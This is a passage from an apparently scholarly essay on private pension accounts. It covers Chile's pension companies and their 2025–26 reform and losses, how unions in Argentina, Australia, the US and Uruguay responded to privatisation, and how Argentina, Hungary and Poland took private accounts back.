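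This time the companies sought public support. Habitat and Cuprum held their first assemblies of savers in 2017, and the main employers' federation had already published its own pension proposals. Bachelet sent her bills to Congress only in August 2017, seven months before she left office, and they did not pass. Her successor, Sebastián Piñera, also proposed a new employer contribution, but his bill kept it in individual accounts.

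Bril-Mascarenhas and Maillet conclude that neither the industry's accumulated power nor its tactics would have been enough alone. The sequence of events fits their conclusion. In each conflict, the companies could accept whatever the state paid for and concentrated on who would be allowed to manage contributions, while a divided coalition ran out of time. A study of one country cannot establish how a weaker industry would have done against the same divided coalitions.

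### The withdrawals and two rejected constitutions

In a year, savers took more money out of the pension system than No+AFP had achieved through all its marches. In July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress allowed everyone to withdraw 10 per cent of their pension savings. Only the president can propose changes to social security under the constitution, and Piñera opposed the idea, so legislators added the withdrawal to the constitution as a temporary article, with help from members of his own coalition. A second withdrawal followed that December through an ordinary law, which the government proposed in place of the legislators' text. In April 2021, legislators amended the constitution again to allow a third.

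People withdrew a total of about 50 billion dollars, around a quarter of what the funds had held. Millions emptied their accounts. To fund the withdrawals, the companies had to sell large amounts of bonds and deposits, and the central bank, now led by Mario Marcel, bought bank securities to keep prices from collapsing. Long-term interest rates rose, and mortgages became more expensive, with shorter terms. Inflation reached 14.1 per cent in August 2022, though government aid and world prices also pushed it up. A proposal for a fourth withdrawal failed in Congress at the end of 2021.

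The withdrawals were the closest Chile has come to a test of structural power. Pension savings and credit turned out to be linked, and politicians changed their behaviour after seeing this. Gabriel Boric had voted for the withdrawals as a left-wing deputy, but after becoming president in March 2022, with Marcel as his finance minister, he opposed a fifth. The withdrawals did limited damage to the pension companies, because they earn their fees on wages, which people were still receiving.

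Meanwhile, Chileans were deciding whether to replace Pinochet's 1980 constitution, which had been amended many times. Huge protests in October 2019, in which low pensions were a common complaint, had forced the parties to agree to a vote. An elected convention with a left-wing majority wrote a draft that put social security under a public system. A campaign called *Con mi plata no* ("not with my money") collected more than 60,000 signatures for a clause to make existing savings untouchable, but the convention rejected it. In September 2022, 62 per cent of voters rejected the draft. A second body, with a right-wing majority, wrote a draft guaranteeing that workers own their savings and may choose a private manager. In December 2023, 56 per cent of voters rejected that draft too. Each text covered hundreds of other matters, so neither result is strong evidence of voters' views on pensions.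 The companies still operated under the old constitution, and the government now needed the opposition's votes.

### What the 2025 reform changed

Boric's first bill, in November 2022, would have ended the pension companies in their existing form. A public body would have kept the accounts, private and public firms would have competed only to invest the money, and all of a new 6 per cent employer contribution would have gone to social insurance. The government had no majority in either house, so it bargained with the centre-right for two years. In January 2025 Congress passed a much altered version, which became Law 21.735.

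The law raises the employer's contribution in yearly steps, to reach 8.5 per cent of wages in 2033. Employers were already paying about 1.5 points of this to insure workers against disability and death, so most accounts give the new contribution as 7 per cent. La Prensa Austral's *Reforma de pensiones* (2026) gives the amounts that applied from August 2026.

| Where the employer's contribution goes | August 2026 | When complete | Who manages it |
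|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's individual account | 0.1% of wages | 4.5% | The worker's pension company |
| "Protected return" contribution | 0.9% | 1.5% | New state fund |
| Social insurance, including higher pensions for women | 2.5% | 2.5% | New state fund |
| Total | 3.5% | 8.5% | |

The protected return contribution is in effect a loan from workers to the state. It works much like the notional accounts of Poland and Sweden. The fund repays workers with interest when they retire, and until then the money helps pay current retirees a supplement based on how many years they contributed. After about twenty years, the contribution begins to move into individual accounts.

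For somebody earning 1,000 a month, the pension company used to receive 100 for the account. It will receive 145 when the reform is complete, and eventually 160. The companies kept the original contribution and will manage most of the new one, while the state gained its own pool. Boric's plan to separate account-keeping from investment was dropped during the bargaining.

The companies did lose some of their protection from competition. Every two years, starting in 2027, the regulator will pick a tenth of existing savers and assign them to the company that offers the lowest fee, unless they object. Hardly any of them would have switched on their own. The 2008 auction covered only new workers, whose balances were zero, but under the new one companies could lose existing customers. The president of the companies' association told Cofré (2026), in *Presidente de la Asociación de AFP por reforma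 previsional*, that the new auction changes competition across the industry. The law also replaces the five current funds, which differ by risk, with funds for each generation, and penalises companies whose returns fall too far below a benchmark portfolio.

### The Kast government and the losses of 2026

José Antonio Kast, the younger brother of Miguel Kast, took office in March 2026 after beating Jeannette Jara, who had steered the 2025 pension law through Congress as labour minister. His Republican Party had voted against the law, but his government introduced its central measure, the protected return contribution, on schedule in August.

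The government has been less certain about competition. In July, Marusic (2026) reported in *El dilema del gobierno en la reforma de pensiones* that officials were considering postponing or redesigning the auction, but had not decided and knew they would need Congress to agree. Existing pension companies had been raising alarms about the auction. Nicolás Glisser, who wants to start a pension company called Multiplica, asked the government to keep to the timetable. He told Marusic, in *Futura AFP Multiplica llama a mantener plazo de implementación de la licitación* (2026), that the auction would not disturb the capital market or reduce the funds' returns. Warning that a reform will disturb the capital market is a use of structural power, and in this case a prospective competitor disputed the warning. In October the auction was still due in 2027, and both Multiplica and Fintual, an investment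 start-up, planned to enter (Marusic, 2026, *Las definiciones de Fintual y Multiplica*).

Smaller decisions may matter for these entrants. The law lets a state agency, the IPS, sell account administration, so that a new company need not build its own. La Tercera's *Reforma previsional* (2026) reported that the government withdrew the decree setting the agency's prices in June. Without a price, an entrant cannot easily work out what fee to bid. Established companies have also resisted the benchmark rules. In Marusic's *La advertencia de Habitat por futuros castigos a las AFP por rentabilidad* (2026), a Habitat executive called the penalties commercially catastrophic and compared the benchmark to a shopping list written by the regulator.

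Then the safest funds lost money. The companies had made large bets with interest rate swaps, contracts that gain or lose value as rates move, and lost heavily when American rates rose. Fund E, the most conservative, which many people near retirement choose, fell by 10.39 per cent after inflation between January and September 2026. Joaquín Cortez, the pensions regulator, told a committee of deputies that losses on the swaps exceeded 10 billion dollars at the end of September and had shrunk to about 7 billion in October, as CNN Chile's *Superintendente de Pensiones eleva a US$ 10.000 millones las pérdidas de valoración* reported. The central bank later put the losses through September at more than 14 billion dollars, including those already realised, according to 24EcoNews' *AFP pension funds face $14 billion derivatives loss* (2026). That is about 7 per cent of all the savings.

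The regulator had seen the risk. It summoned the companies' managers in late 2024, ordered them to tighten their risk policies in January 2025, and told their boards at the end of that year that the positions were still growing. The companies had themselves warned about the risk of derivatives while increasing their own holdings, according to Perfil's *Fondos de pensión chilenos alertaron por riesgo en derivados* (2026), a Bloomberg story. The regulator did not impose a hard limit until April 2026, when it capped the expected loss in a stress scenario at 2 per cent of the two most conservative funds.

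Savers bore nearly all of the loss. The companies must keep a reserve worth 1 per cent of the funds and invest it the same way, so their share of a 14 billion dollar loss would be around 140 million. Their fees did not fall. Whether they pay more depends on the regulator. *Chile's Safest Pension Fund Still Down 7.6%* (Mason, 2026) reported that it has opened proceedings against all seven companies.

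Congress wanted to go further, so it wrote into the 2027 budget orders for an independent audit of the companies' derivatives since 2024 and for the regulator to seek compensation from them in court. The government has asked the Constitutional Court to strike out both, along with 23 other clauses. It argues that only the president may propose spending of this kind and that an annual budget cannot rewrite permanent law, according to Buitrago's *Kast busca frenar auditoría a fondos de pensiones y acciones indemnizatorias* (2026), published by the left-leaning outlet El Ciudadano. Because the objection covers far more than pensions, it is not good evidence that the government is trying to shield the companies, though a win would still do so. Cortez has also opposed excluding the companies from managing savings for housing, saying it is a bad idea to legislate in the heat of a crisis, according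 to Pelfort's *Superintendente de Pensiones por exclusión de las AFP en el ahorro* (2026).

### Other explanations for the companies' survival

The constitution explains much of why the pension companies were hard to challenge. Laws on social security need an absolute majority of all members of each house, only the president can propose them, and until 2006 the senate included unelected members who mostly sided with the right. The electoral system used through the 2013 election also gave the right more seats than its votes would otherwise have earned. In the 1990s a serious attack on the companies would have failed in the senate whatever the companies did. In 2014 Bachelet's coalition had 67 of 120 deputies and 21 of 38 senators, enough to pass a pension law if it voted together, but her proposal for a state pension company still failed. The first and third withdrawals from pension savings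 were constitutional amendments, which needed an even larger majority, and both passed. The rules therefore stopped divided or unenthusiastic legislators much more reliably than determined ones.

Chile's public finances are a stronger rival to the business power explanation, and Bril-Mascarenhas and Maillet cannot rule them out because they study only one country. Ending private accounts would have brought the Chilean state money at first, because it would have received contributions immediately and paid most of the extra pensions later. Governments short of cash took over accounts elsewhere for this reason. But Chile's central government owed only about 4 per cent of GDP in 2007 and had large savings from copper, so it could pay for both the transition and Bachelet's new pension. By 2025 the debt was above 40 per cent, and the government that passed the reform chose to borrow part of the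 new contribution from workers. The timing suggests that strong public finances protected the companies at least as well as their lobbyists did.

Ideology mattered too, since the economists who ran the finance ministry under centre-left presidents generally accepted individual accounts. But someone who believed in markets should have welcomed more competitors, yet Congress kept the banks out in 2007 and 2008 and did not approve auctions for existing savers until 2025. The companies' interests explain that pattern better than belief in markets does, although someone could have opposed the banks' entry out of sincere distrust.

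José Piñera told the junta that owning an account would give workers a stake in the system, and he was partly right. During the debate on the 2025 law, polls regularly found that most people wanted the new contribution to go into their own account, even though most voters had been unhappy with the private system for decades. People can dislike the low pensions or the companies and still want to keep what they have saved. They were attached to their savings, which they withdrew when Congress let them, but showed little loyalty to the firms that managed the money. The 2027 auction will move a tenth of savers to a cheaper company, with their savings still in their own names.

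## When unions opposed private pensions, and when they became fund managers

Chilean unions passed up the chance to run pension accounts in 1975, and by 1980 the dictatorship had dissolved the largest union federation and did not need to bargain with the rest. Unions in democracies have had more say over pension reform and have wanted different things from it.

Unions' first concern is usually their members' benefits. *Labouring against Neoliberalism*, an article on market reforms in Latin America, finds that unions fought pension reform harder than privatization of industry, freer trade or new tax laws, because pension reform imposed severe losses on more unions. A tariff cut mainly hurts unions whose industries compete with imports, whereas a pension cut hurts nearly all unions.

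Unions can also lose influence when pensions are privatized. Many public schemes give them seats on the governing board, and the ILO found that private accounts ended workers' participation in management. Public Services International, a global federation of public-sector unions, cites this finding in its case against privatization.

A union that runs a pension fund gains fees, jobs, directors' pay and regular contact with workers. It may also vote the shares the fund owns. But it then has the same reason as any other fee-earning incumbent to defend the rule that supplies the money, and the customers paying the fees are its own members.

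### Argentina: a separate price for each faction

President Carlos Menem sent Congress a pension bill in June 1992. He led the Peronist party, whose oldest allies were the unions of the General Confederation of Labour (CGT). The bill would have moved every worker under 45 into an individual account, without promising to recognise their past contributions to the public scheme. A 44-year-old who had contributed since the age of 20 could have lost 24 years of pension rights. Walter Schulthess, the official in charge, later said that the government had wanted to avoid recognising a $65 billion debt.

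Mariano Nino's *Reforma previsional*, which follows the bargaining through parliamentary debates and two newspapers, finds that every deputy with a union background opposed the bill at first. Menem had pushed through other reforms by decree, but investors in pension companies wanted the security of a law. Passing one required a quorum of 129 deputies, which he could not reach without the union deputies. In August the government agreed to recognise past contributions and to keep a basic public pension for everyone. It then won over the unions one faction at a time.

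The "Club of Friends", the unions closest to Menem, agreed to support private pensions in November 1992, two weeks after the CGT had held a general strike. In return, they demanded that unions be allowed to set up their own pension companies. The banks disliked this, so the government promised them that each worker would choose a company individually, so a union could not enroll its members as a block.

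The "critical Menemists" insisted on a public competitor. Congress let the state-owned Banco Nación open a pension company, and the state guaranteed that savers would earn at least the bank's own savings rate in pesos or an international deposit rate in dollars. The banks protested that no private company could match this guarantee.

The "dissidents", most of them allies of Lorenzo Miguel, leader of the Peronist unions' political organisation, were the last to give way, in April 1993, when the government was a few votes short of its quorum. They won the right for workers to stay in the public scheme, and an extra pension for those who did. The government had called this point non-negotiable, but it conceded because it expected mainly the low-paid to stay, which would leave the most profitable customers to the private companies.

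A newer federation, the CTA, refused to negotiate. It marched against the law and advised its members to stay in the public scheme.

Only some of these concessions had much effect in practice. Jard da Silva (2008), in *Novos modelos previdenciários na América Latina*, points out that the law assigned workers who expressed no choice to the private companies, and that nobody who joined a private company could return to the public system. The right to stay in the public system therefore helped only workers who knew about it and used it. Just before the new system opened in 1994, Menem abolished the Banco Nación guarantee by decree, and the deputies who had made it a condition of their votes accepted this. The unions kept their right to own pension companies.

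Researchers disagree about whether the CGT sold out. Nino thinks the government bought the Club of Friends with a share of the pension business, but that the other factions had mixed motives and improved the law. Araya, Barría and Drouillas credit the CGT with more strength. Union deputies held at least a third of the seats on the lower house's labour committee throughout the 1990s, and the government was bargaining over several matters at once, including money for the health funds that unions ran. Because the CGT settled these matters together, nobody can say how much the pension companies alone mattered to it. The final law was much better for workers than the first draft, and by Nino's account many union deputies bargained because they feared Menem would otherwise impose that draft.

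The unions that went into business also needed income. *El sindicalismo empresarial en los años 90* (Haidar 2016) studies the electricity workers' union in Buenos Aires, which grew from 300 members in 1943 to about 30,000 in 1975. By then employers were paying 7.5 per cent of the wage bill into its social funds. The dictatorship that took power in 1976 seized control of the union and interrupted this income, and the sale of the state electricity company in 1992 led to heavy job losses. That year the national federation of electricity unions approved a plan to move into pensions, insurance, banking, energy, pharmacies and travel. One of its leaders later described the organisation as "a private company with a social spirit". Haidar sees the businesses as a new way for the union to support itself after the old one collapsed. Other scholars see leaders selling services to captive customers.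 Both explanations can be true, and Haidar's evidence comes from only one unusually rich union.

The pension companies disappointed as a source of income. Twenty-six firms entered the market in 1994, and twelve were left by 2003. In 2001 the four largest, all backed by banks, had 74 per cent of the members. Like Mexico's companies, they charged high fees, taking 2.4 per cent of wages for administration out of a contribution of 11 per cent.

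### Australia: saving instead of a wage rise

Australian unions had no wage-related public pension to defend. The Age Pension is a flat, means-tested payment that the state funds from general taxes. Workplace pensions, known as superannuation, covered about two in five employees in the mid-1980s, and managers and public servants were far more likely to have one than cleaners or builders.

Under an agreement with the Labor government called the Accord, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) limited its wage claims in return for social benefits. In 1985 the two sides agreed that workers would take a 3 per cent productivity rise as pension fund contributions instead of pay. The government wanted to slow inflation, and money in a fund could not push up consumer prices. The ACTU wanted pensions for people who had never had them. The national wage tribunal accepted the principle in 1986,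 and unions negotiated the contributions industry by industry. In 1992 Parliament made them compulsory for nearly all employers. The rate has since risen in steps, reaching 12 per cent of wages in July 2025.

Unions and employers' associations set up industry funds to receive the money. These have no shareholders, so any surplus stays with the members. Unions and employers typically each nominate half of the board, and decisions need a two-thirds majority, so neither side can act alone. Industrial awards, the legal agreements that set minimum conditions in each trade, named particular funds as the default for workers who didn't choose one. Australia's funds received whole workforces this way, whereas Argentina's unions had to recruit savers one at a time.

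In 2004, for-profit "retail" funds, run mainly by banks and insurers, held about a third of superannuation assets, and industry funds held about a sixth. By 2025, industry funds held more than a third and retail funds about a fifth of a total worth over 4 trillion Australian dollars. Most of the rest is in public-sector funds and small funds that families manage for themselves.

Performance explains part of this change. In early 2019 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, published an inquiry report, *Superannuation: Assessing Efficiency and Competitiveness*. The commission found that not-for-profit funds, which include the industry funds, had systematically earned more than retail funds, and that differences in what they invested in did not explain the whole gap. Estimates of the gap for the preceding decade range from one to two percentage points a year. A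 one-point gap over forty years reduces the final balance by about a fifth. Retail funds also charged more on average, although their fees had been falling while those of industry funds had changed little. The commission found bad funds of both kinds, but more of them were retail.

The retail funds' reputation suffered more from the 2018 royal commission into misconduct in banking, superannuation and financial services, led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne. Banks and the insurer AMP had charged customers, including some who had died, for financial advice they never received. A fund manager owned by the Commonwealth Bank had been slow to move members into the cheaper default products that the law required. Hayne traced much of this to a conflict between a trustee's duty to savers and its parent company's interest in profit. The commission also questioned industry funds about their political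 advertising and the sports tickets they gave to employers. Hayne recommended banning such gifts, which can influence an employer's choice of default fund, but he did not recommend ending the joint boards. The hearings examined selected cases of suspected wrongdoing, so the Productivity Commission's figures are better evidence of how ordinary savers fared.

Critics, among them conservative politicians and the retail funds, say the unions have become incumbents. The industry funds pay fees to directors whom unions nominate, and some have paid unions for sponsorship and marketing. In 2024 the prudential regulator ordered independent reviews of two building industry funds, Cbus and BUSSQ, after allegations of criminal conduct in the construction union that helps govern them. Conservative governments tried in 2015 and 2017 to require that a third of directors be independent, but both attempts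 failed in the Senate.

Default status also protected weak funds. A 2021 law introduced an annual performance test, and 13 of the 76 default products failed the first test. They included bank products as well as LUCRF, which a union had founded, and Maritime Super, which served dockworkers and seafarers. Both later merged into larger industry funds. Under the same law, workers keep their existing fund when they change jobs unless they choose another, so fewer people now join the fund named in their new award.

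The most serious objection concerns wages. The industry funds campaigned for years to raise the compulsory contribution from 9.5 to 12 per cent. In 2020 the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, estimated that workers pay for about 80 per cent of such increases through lower wage rises over the following few years. The 1985 deal openly traded wage rises for pensions, but the ACTU was then deciding for workers who mostly had no pension. By 2020 the unions held half the board seats at funds that grow with every increase, and a low-paid worker might reasonably have preferred the cash.

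### The United States: pressure on the firms that might have gained

Social Security, the American public pension, is a pay-as-you-go scheme funded by 12.4 per cent of wages up to a ceiling, with employers paying half. In February 2005 President George W. Bush proposed letting workers under 55 put up to 4 of those 12.4 points into an individual account. They would have given up part of their public pension, equal to the diverted contributions plus interest of 3 per cent a year above inflation, so workers whose accounts earned less than that would have been worse off. The administration estimated the transition cost at about 750 billion dollars over the first ten years.

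American unions did not object to investing pensions in shares. Many unions govern workplace pension plans jointly with employers, and public employees elect some of the trustees of large state plans. Because these plans hire investment firms, unions had a way to influence firms that might otherwise have paid for advertising in support of Bush.

The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, asked investment firms for their position on private Social Security accounts and picketed the offices of some that belonged to business coalitions backing them. Two firms, Edward Jones and Waddell & Reed, left one such coalition early in 2005. On 31 March union members demonstrated in dozens of cities against Charles Schwab and Wachovia. The implied threat was that pension plans might take their business elsewhere. In May the Labor Department warned the AFL-CIO that trustees may not use a plan's money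 to pursue a political aim, since the law obliges them to act only in the interest of its members. Trustees therefore could not lawfully choose an investment firm for its views on Social Security.

The firms also had little to lose by withdrawing. The White House had modelled the accounts on the low-cost savings plan for federal employees, with central record-keeping and an expected charge of about 0.3 per cent of assets. Unlike Chile's reform, Bush's plan offered Wall Street only a few large, low-fee contracts, which were hardly worth antagonising existing clients for.

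No bill reached a vote in either house. Unions paid for much of the campaign group Americans United to Protect Social Security, and AARP, the lobby for older Americans, which had some 35 million members, spent heavily against the accounts. The Democrats had more than enough senators to block a bill and stayed united, while many Republicans were afraid of the issue. With that many Democratic senators opposed, the accounts would probably have failed even without the pickets. The unions' campaign made it easier for Democrats to hold out, and it kept some of the other side's money from being spent on broadcast advertising.

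### Uruguay: a referendum against the pension companies

Uruguay has had a mixed system since 1996. Part of a worker's contribution goes to the public pension, and part may go to one of four pension companies (AFAPs). The state owns one of them, República, which was the most profitable of the four, according to the Uruguayan weekly Búsqueda (2024). In 2023 a centre-right government raised the normal retirement age from 60 to 65 in stages. The country's only union federation, the PIT-CNT, responded by collecting signatures for a constitutional amendment.

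According to Usina de Percepción Ciudadana's *Plebiscito de seguridad social* (2024), the proposal would have abolished the AFAPs and individual saving, raised the minimum pension to the level of the minimum wage, and allowed people to retire at 60 after thirty years of work. Uruguayans voted on it alongside the general election of 27 October 2024. It needed more than half the vote and won 38.8 per cent. Turnout was 89.52 per cent, according to International IDEA's *Uruguay* (2024), and voting is compulsory, so apathy does not explain the defeat.

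In July, a poll by Usina de Percepción Ciudadana found that 80 per cent of people agreed with the proposal's higher minimum pension and 69 per cent with retirement at 60. But only 29 per cent were sure they would vote for the amendment, and 33 per cent had not decided. Uruguayans approve an amendment by putting a "Yes" slip in the envelope with their ballot. There is no "No" slip, so leaving out the "Yes" slip counts as a vote against. If everyone who was sure in July voted yes, fewer than a third of the undecided did.

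One explanation is that party leaders told people not to vote for the amendment. FEE, an American free-market organisation, reports that all the governing coalition's candidates, three former presidents and the head of the left-wing Frente Amplio coalition opposed it. FEE wrongly says that only the unions supported it, as the Communist and Socialist parties, both members of the Frente Amplio, did too. Yamandú Orsi, the Frente Amplio's presidential candidate, spoke out against the amendment, and the coalition won 43.9 per cent of the vote. The amendment came within about five points of that, so a good many of his voters probably voted for it anyway.

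Another explanation is that voters feared the financial consequences. Before the vote, the credit rating agency DBRS said this amendment was the more worrying for lenders of the two on the ballot. In a Reuters report carried by Swissinfo, analysts warned of heavier public debt, legal disputes over the transfer of the savings and the loss of Uruguay's investment-grade rating. Chile's companies had the same kind of structural power, but in Uruguay it influenced voters as well as ministers. The warnings had some substance. The state would have received contributions at once, and Pension Policy International puts the savings to be transferred at $22.5 billion, but the earlier retirement age and higher minimum pension would have cost money every year.

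Savers may also have wanted to keep their accounts, as Chileans did. The vote cannot show how many did, because nobody could vote on the AFAPs separately. The industry was unpopular, and the PIT-CNT may have hoped that combining its abolition with two popular promises would get abolition passed. But this also let opponents defend the industry by pointing to the cost of the promises. The head of the private companies' association told RankiaPro that the association had expected the result. The PIT-CNT replied that the AFAPs would not last much longer.

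### What predicts a union's choice

| Case | Effect of the accounts on the public pension | Role for unions | Party in power | What unions did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 1992–93 | Replaced part of it | Could own pension companies | Ally | CGT resisted, then bargained; CTA refused |
| Australia, 1985–92 | Came on top of it | Half the seats on fund boards | Ally | Asked for the accounts |
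| United States, 2005 | Would have replaced part of it | None | Opponent | Fought the plan |
| Uruguay, 2024 | Already replaced part of it | None in the private companies | Opponent | Tried to abolish the companies |

In the four cases, the effect of private accounts on the public pension best fits the positions unions took. Unions asked for accounts that added to what members already had and resisted accounts that took some of it away. In Argentina, most union resistance ended as the government restored past contributions and then let workers stay in the public scheme.

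Party ties explain unions' tactics better than their aims. *From Populism To Neoliberalism*, the political scientist María Victoria Murillo's comparison of Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela, examines why some unions endorsed the market reforms of allied governments while others rejected them. Murillo's wider work suggests that union leaders hold back when their own party governs, unless rivals are competing for their members. The PIT-CNT disliked the AFAPs throughout the Frente Amplio's time in office, from 2005 to 2020, and took them to a referendum only when the right was in power. But the CGT called a general strike against a Peronist president, and the PIT-CNT went ahead with its 2024 referendum although the Frente Amplio's candidate opposed the amendment.

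The effect of offering unions a role in running the funds is harder to judge, because the American and Uruguayan unions received no such offer. The best evidence comes from Argentina, where the unions all faced the same president and the same bill. The first to accept were those that could go into business, while the CTA, which did not want to, never accepted. Its refusal may reflect ideology as well as the lack of a worthwhile offer. *Protecting the "outsiders"* (Puricelli 2018) finds that left-wing federations in Argentina and Uruguay treated social protection as a human right, and that the CTA, unlike the CGT, had no privileged access to the state. Such a federation had little to gain from a pension company.

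Unions' continued support for private pension accounts depends on what they received. In Australia, the unions' funds became the default, which brought in money from every new worker, and the unions have fought for higher contributions ever since. Argentine unions got a licence to compete with banks for customers, and the CGT supported the government's takeover of the accounts in 2008.

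## How governments took private pensions back

Argentina took over its workers' pension accounts in 2008 mainly because the government needed money, and Hungary and Poland followed between 2010 and 2014 for similar reasons. Private accounts cost a state money from the day they open. The state can undo most of that cost, at least on paper, by passing a law to take the accounts back.

### The arithmetic

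Suppose workers in a country with a GDP of 1,000 billion pay 90 billion a year into a pay-as-you-go pension, and the state spends all of it on current pensioners. The government then diverts a third of the contributions to private accounts. It now collects 60 billion but still owes pensioners 90 billion, so it has to find another 30 billion a year, or 3 per cent of GDP. If it borrows the money, its deficit rises by that amount. It starts to save on pensions only when the first account holders retire, decades later.

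If we ignore interest and growth, after ten years the state has borrowed 300 billion and the accounts hold 300 billion minus fees. If the pension companies have put 60 per cent of that into government bonds, the state owes 180 billion to its own workers' accounts. If it takes the accounts back, it can cancel those bonds and sell the other 120 billion of assets to repay other lenders. Public debt falls by up to 30 per cent of GDP, and the yearly deficit of 30 billion disappears.

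In return, the state owes the savers bigger public pensions, worth roughly 300 billion. Official deficit and debt figures count bonds but not future pensions, so replacing the bonds with this promise lowers the reported debt.

The swap's terms determine whether it saves the state money in the long run. If the state borrows 100 at 3 per cent a year above inflation, it owes 243 after thirty years. If it instead credits a worker with 100 and a return of 1.5 per cent above inflation, it owes 156. The 87 it saves comes from the worker, whose account could have earned the higher rate, less fees. But if the state promises savers more than their accounts were worth, the swap costs it money.

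Altiparmakov (2018), in *Another Look at Causes and Consequences of Pension Privatization Reform Reversals*, applies similar reasoning to the original reforms. Diverting contributions to private accounts improves a state's long-term finances only if the state does not borrow most of the transition cost and the accounts' returns, after fees, are clearly higher than the economic growth rate. He finds that no Eastern European country met both conditions, even before the 2008 financial crisis.

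### How European Union rules counted the gap

European Union governments are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 per cent of GDP and their debts below 60 per cent. In 2004 Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, decided that compulsory private accounts are not part of government, so money paid into them does not count as public revenue. In the example above, the diversion alone would use up the permitted deficit.

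Eurostat gave countries until 2007 to apply the decision, and in 2005 EU leaders agreed to make a shrinking allowance for the cost of pension reform over five years. Counting private contributions as public income lowered Hungary's deficit by 1.1 per cent of GDP in 2005, but by only 0.25 per cent in 2009. In August 2010 nine governments, including those of Hungary and Poland, asked the EU to exclude the cost of their reforms permanently, but they won only limited concessions.

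The rules therefore penalised a country that honoured its old pension promises while saving for new ones. One defence of the rules is that a parliament can reduce its pension promises by raising the retirement age, but cannot reduce what it owes on its bonds without defaulting. But a finance minister who wanted to lower the deficit quickly had few easier options than ending the diversion.

### Argentina, 2008

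Argentina had no EU rules to satisfy, but its government had been largely unable to borrow abroad since its default in 2001 and faced large debt payments in 2009. In July 2008 the Senate rejected an increase in export taxes on soybeans, and the world financial crisis then drove down crop prices. On 21 October President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take over the private accounts.

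The state had already put the accounts at risk in late 2001, when it pressed the pension companies to lend it more money and then defaulted. Many savers blamed the financial industry for the crisis that followed. In 2007 the government let people move back to the public scheme for the first time, made that scheme the default for new workers, and capped the companies' fees. The Argentine chapter of the ILO's *Reversing Pension Privatizations* (Ortiz, Durán-Valverde et al., 2018) shows that contributors to the public scheme rose from 1.4 million to 2.2 million between 2006 and 2007. Contributors to the private scheme fell only from 5.9 million to 5.6 million, which left about seven in ten still with the companies.

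The 2008 law, No. 26.425, closed the private scheme and moved every account holder to the public one without giving them a choice. Congress approved it within a month, by large majorities and almost unchanged. According to Ortiz and colleagues, the state received assets worth 25.5 billion dollars and new contributions worth about 1.2 per cent of GDP a year.

The companies had little time to resist, and their association's president learned of the plan from the newspapers. The association offered to let members choose between the two schemes, to charge no commission when a fund lost money and to pay a minimum pension after five years of contributions instead of thirty. The government ignored the offer. The chapter suggests some financial firms may have been relieved, since they would no longer have to explain small pensions to their customers.

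The law promised savers a pension at least as good as the one they would have had, but nobody could check this because the accounts had never guaranteed a particular pension. By a rough calculation, the public offer was far better for workers about to retire and slightly worse for those with thirty years to go. The public formula paid 1.5 per cent of a worker's average wage for each year of contributions, so fourteen years in the private scheme on a monthly wage of 1,000 earned a claim to 210 a month. If 6 per cent of that wage had reached the account after fees and insurance, and had earned 5 per cent a year above inflation, the account would have held about 14,100, or 59 a month over twenty years of retirement. With thirty more years to grow, the same balance could have reached about 61,000, or 254 a month. The public pension also depended on future governments keeping their word.

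### Hungary, 2010 and 2011

After Hungary's 1998 reform, a saver could expect about three quarters of their pension to come from the public scheme and the rest from a private fund. By 2010, 3.1 million people belonged to these funds.

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in parliament in April 2010. Hungary was then relying on an emergency loan from the International Monetary Fund and the EU, which limited that year's deficit to 3.8 per cent of GDP. Orbán asked the European Commission for a higher limit, but it refused, and talks with the IMF broke down in July. The government then redirected fourteen months of private pension contributions to the state, starting in November.

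The decisive law followed on 13 December. It let savers keep their accounts only if they registered in person by the end of January 2011. Those who did would stop earning rights to the state pension, although their employers would continue to pay for it. Anyone who did nothing returned to the public scheme, and their savings went to the state. About 97 per cent of savers returned. The government later permanently diverted the contributions of those who had stayed, and about a quarter of them then returned as well.

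The funds were legally non-profit associations that belonged to their members, but banks and insurers had founded most of them and earned money by running them. Their industry association protested and supported legal challenges. Many of the same firms were also fighting a new special tax on banks and insurers, which probably cost them more than losing the pension business.

Hungarian savers had few courts to turn to. In November 2010, after the Constitutional Court struck down a retrospective tax on severance pay, parliament removed most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. By early 2012 nearly 8,000 Hungarians had applied to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2013 that court rejected a complaint by a saver who had stayed in a private fund, partly because the savings were still in the account. The ruling did not settle whether the state could make people hand over their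 savings by threatening their public pensions.

The Hungarian state received about 2.9 trillion forints, or 10 per cent of GDP. It paid savers any return they had earned above inflation. Nearly half of the assets were government bonds, which it cancelled, and it sold most of the rest over the next few years. It used some of the proceeds for ordinary spending. The accounting rules then counted the transfer as revenue, so Hungary reported a surplus of about 4 per cent of GDP for 2011. Eurostat changed the rules in 2014, and the figures for 2011 now show a deficit of more than 5 per cent. Public debt fell by less than three percentage points of GDP between 2010 and 2012. The fall was limited partly because the forint lost value, which made the country's foreign debt more expensive.

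### Poland, 2011 to 2014

Polish workers and their employers paid 19.52 per cent of wages towards old-age pensions. Of this, 7.3 points went to private funds called OFEs and the rest to Poland's notional accounts. A law requires the government to take austerity measures when public debt passes 55 per cent of GDP, and the constitution forbids debt above 60 per cent. By 2010 Poland was close to the 55 per cent threshold.

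In 2011 Donald Tusk's centre-right government cut the share going to the OFEs from 7.3 to 2.3 per cent of wages. The other five points went into a new sub-account at ZUS, the public social insurance office, where savers held a recorded claim instead of investments. The state credits the account with interest in line with GDP growth, and savers' families can inherit the balance.

The second step followed a 2013 government review, which estimated that the money sent to the OFEs since 1999 had added about 17 per cent of GDP to public debt. On 3 February 2014 the OFEs handed over 51.5 per cent of every account, worth about 153 billion zlotys in total, and ZUS credited the sum to the sub-accounts. Most of the assets were government bonds, which the state cancelled. The law also banned the OFEs from buying more government bonds and gradually moves what remains in each account to ZUS over the ten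 years before retirement.

Nearly 17 million savers then had four months to choose whether their future contributions would keep going to an OFE. If they did nothing, the contributions would go to ZUS. Just over 2.5 million savers, about 15 per cent, chose an OFE. The law banned the companies from advertising during those months.

The companies, most of them foreign-owned, had campaigned against the changes with the help of well-known economists, most prominently Leszek Balcerowicz, the finance minister who had led Poland's move to a market economy. The companies lost, but the OFEs kept almost half of the assets. In November 2015 the Constitutional Tribunal upheld the transfer but struck down the advertising ban, more than a year after savers had made their choice.

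| | Argentina | Hungary | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
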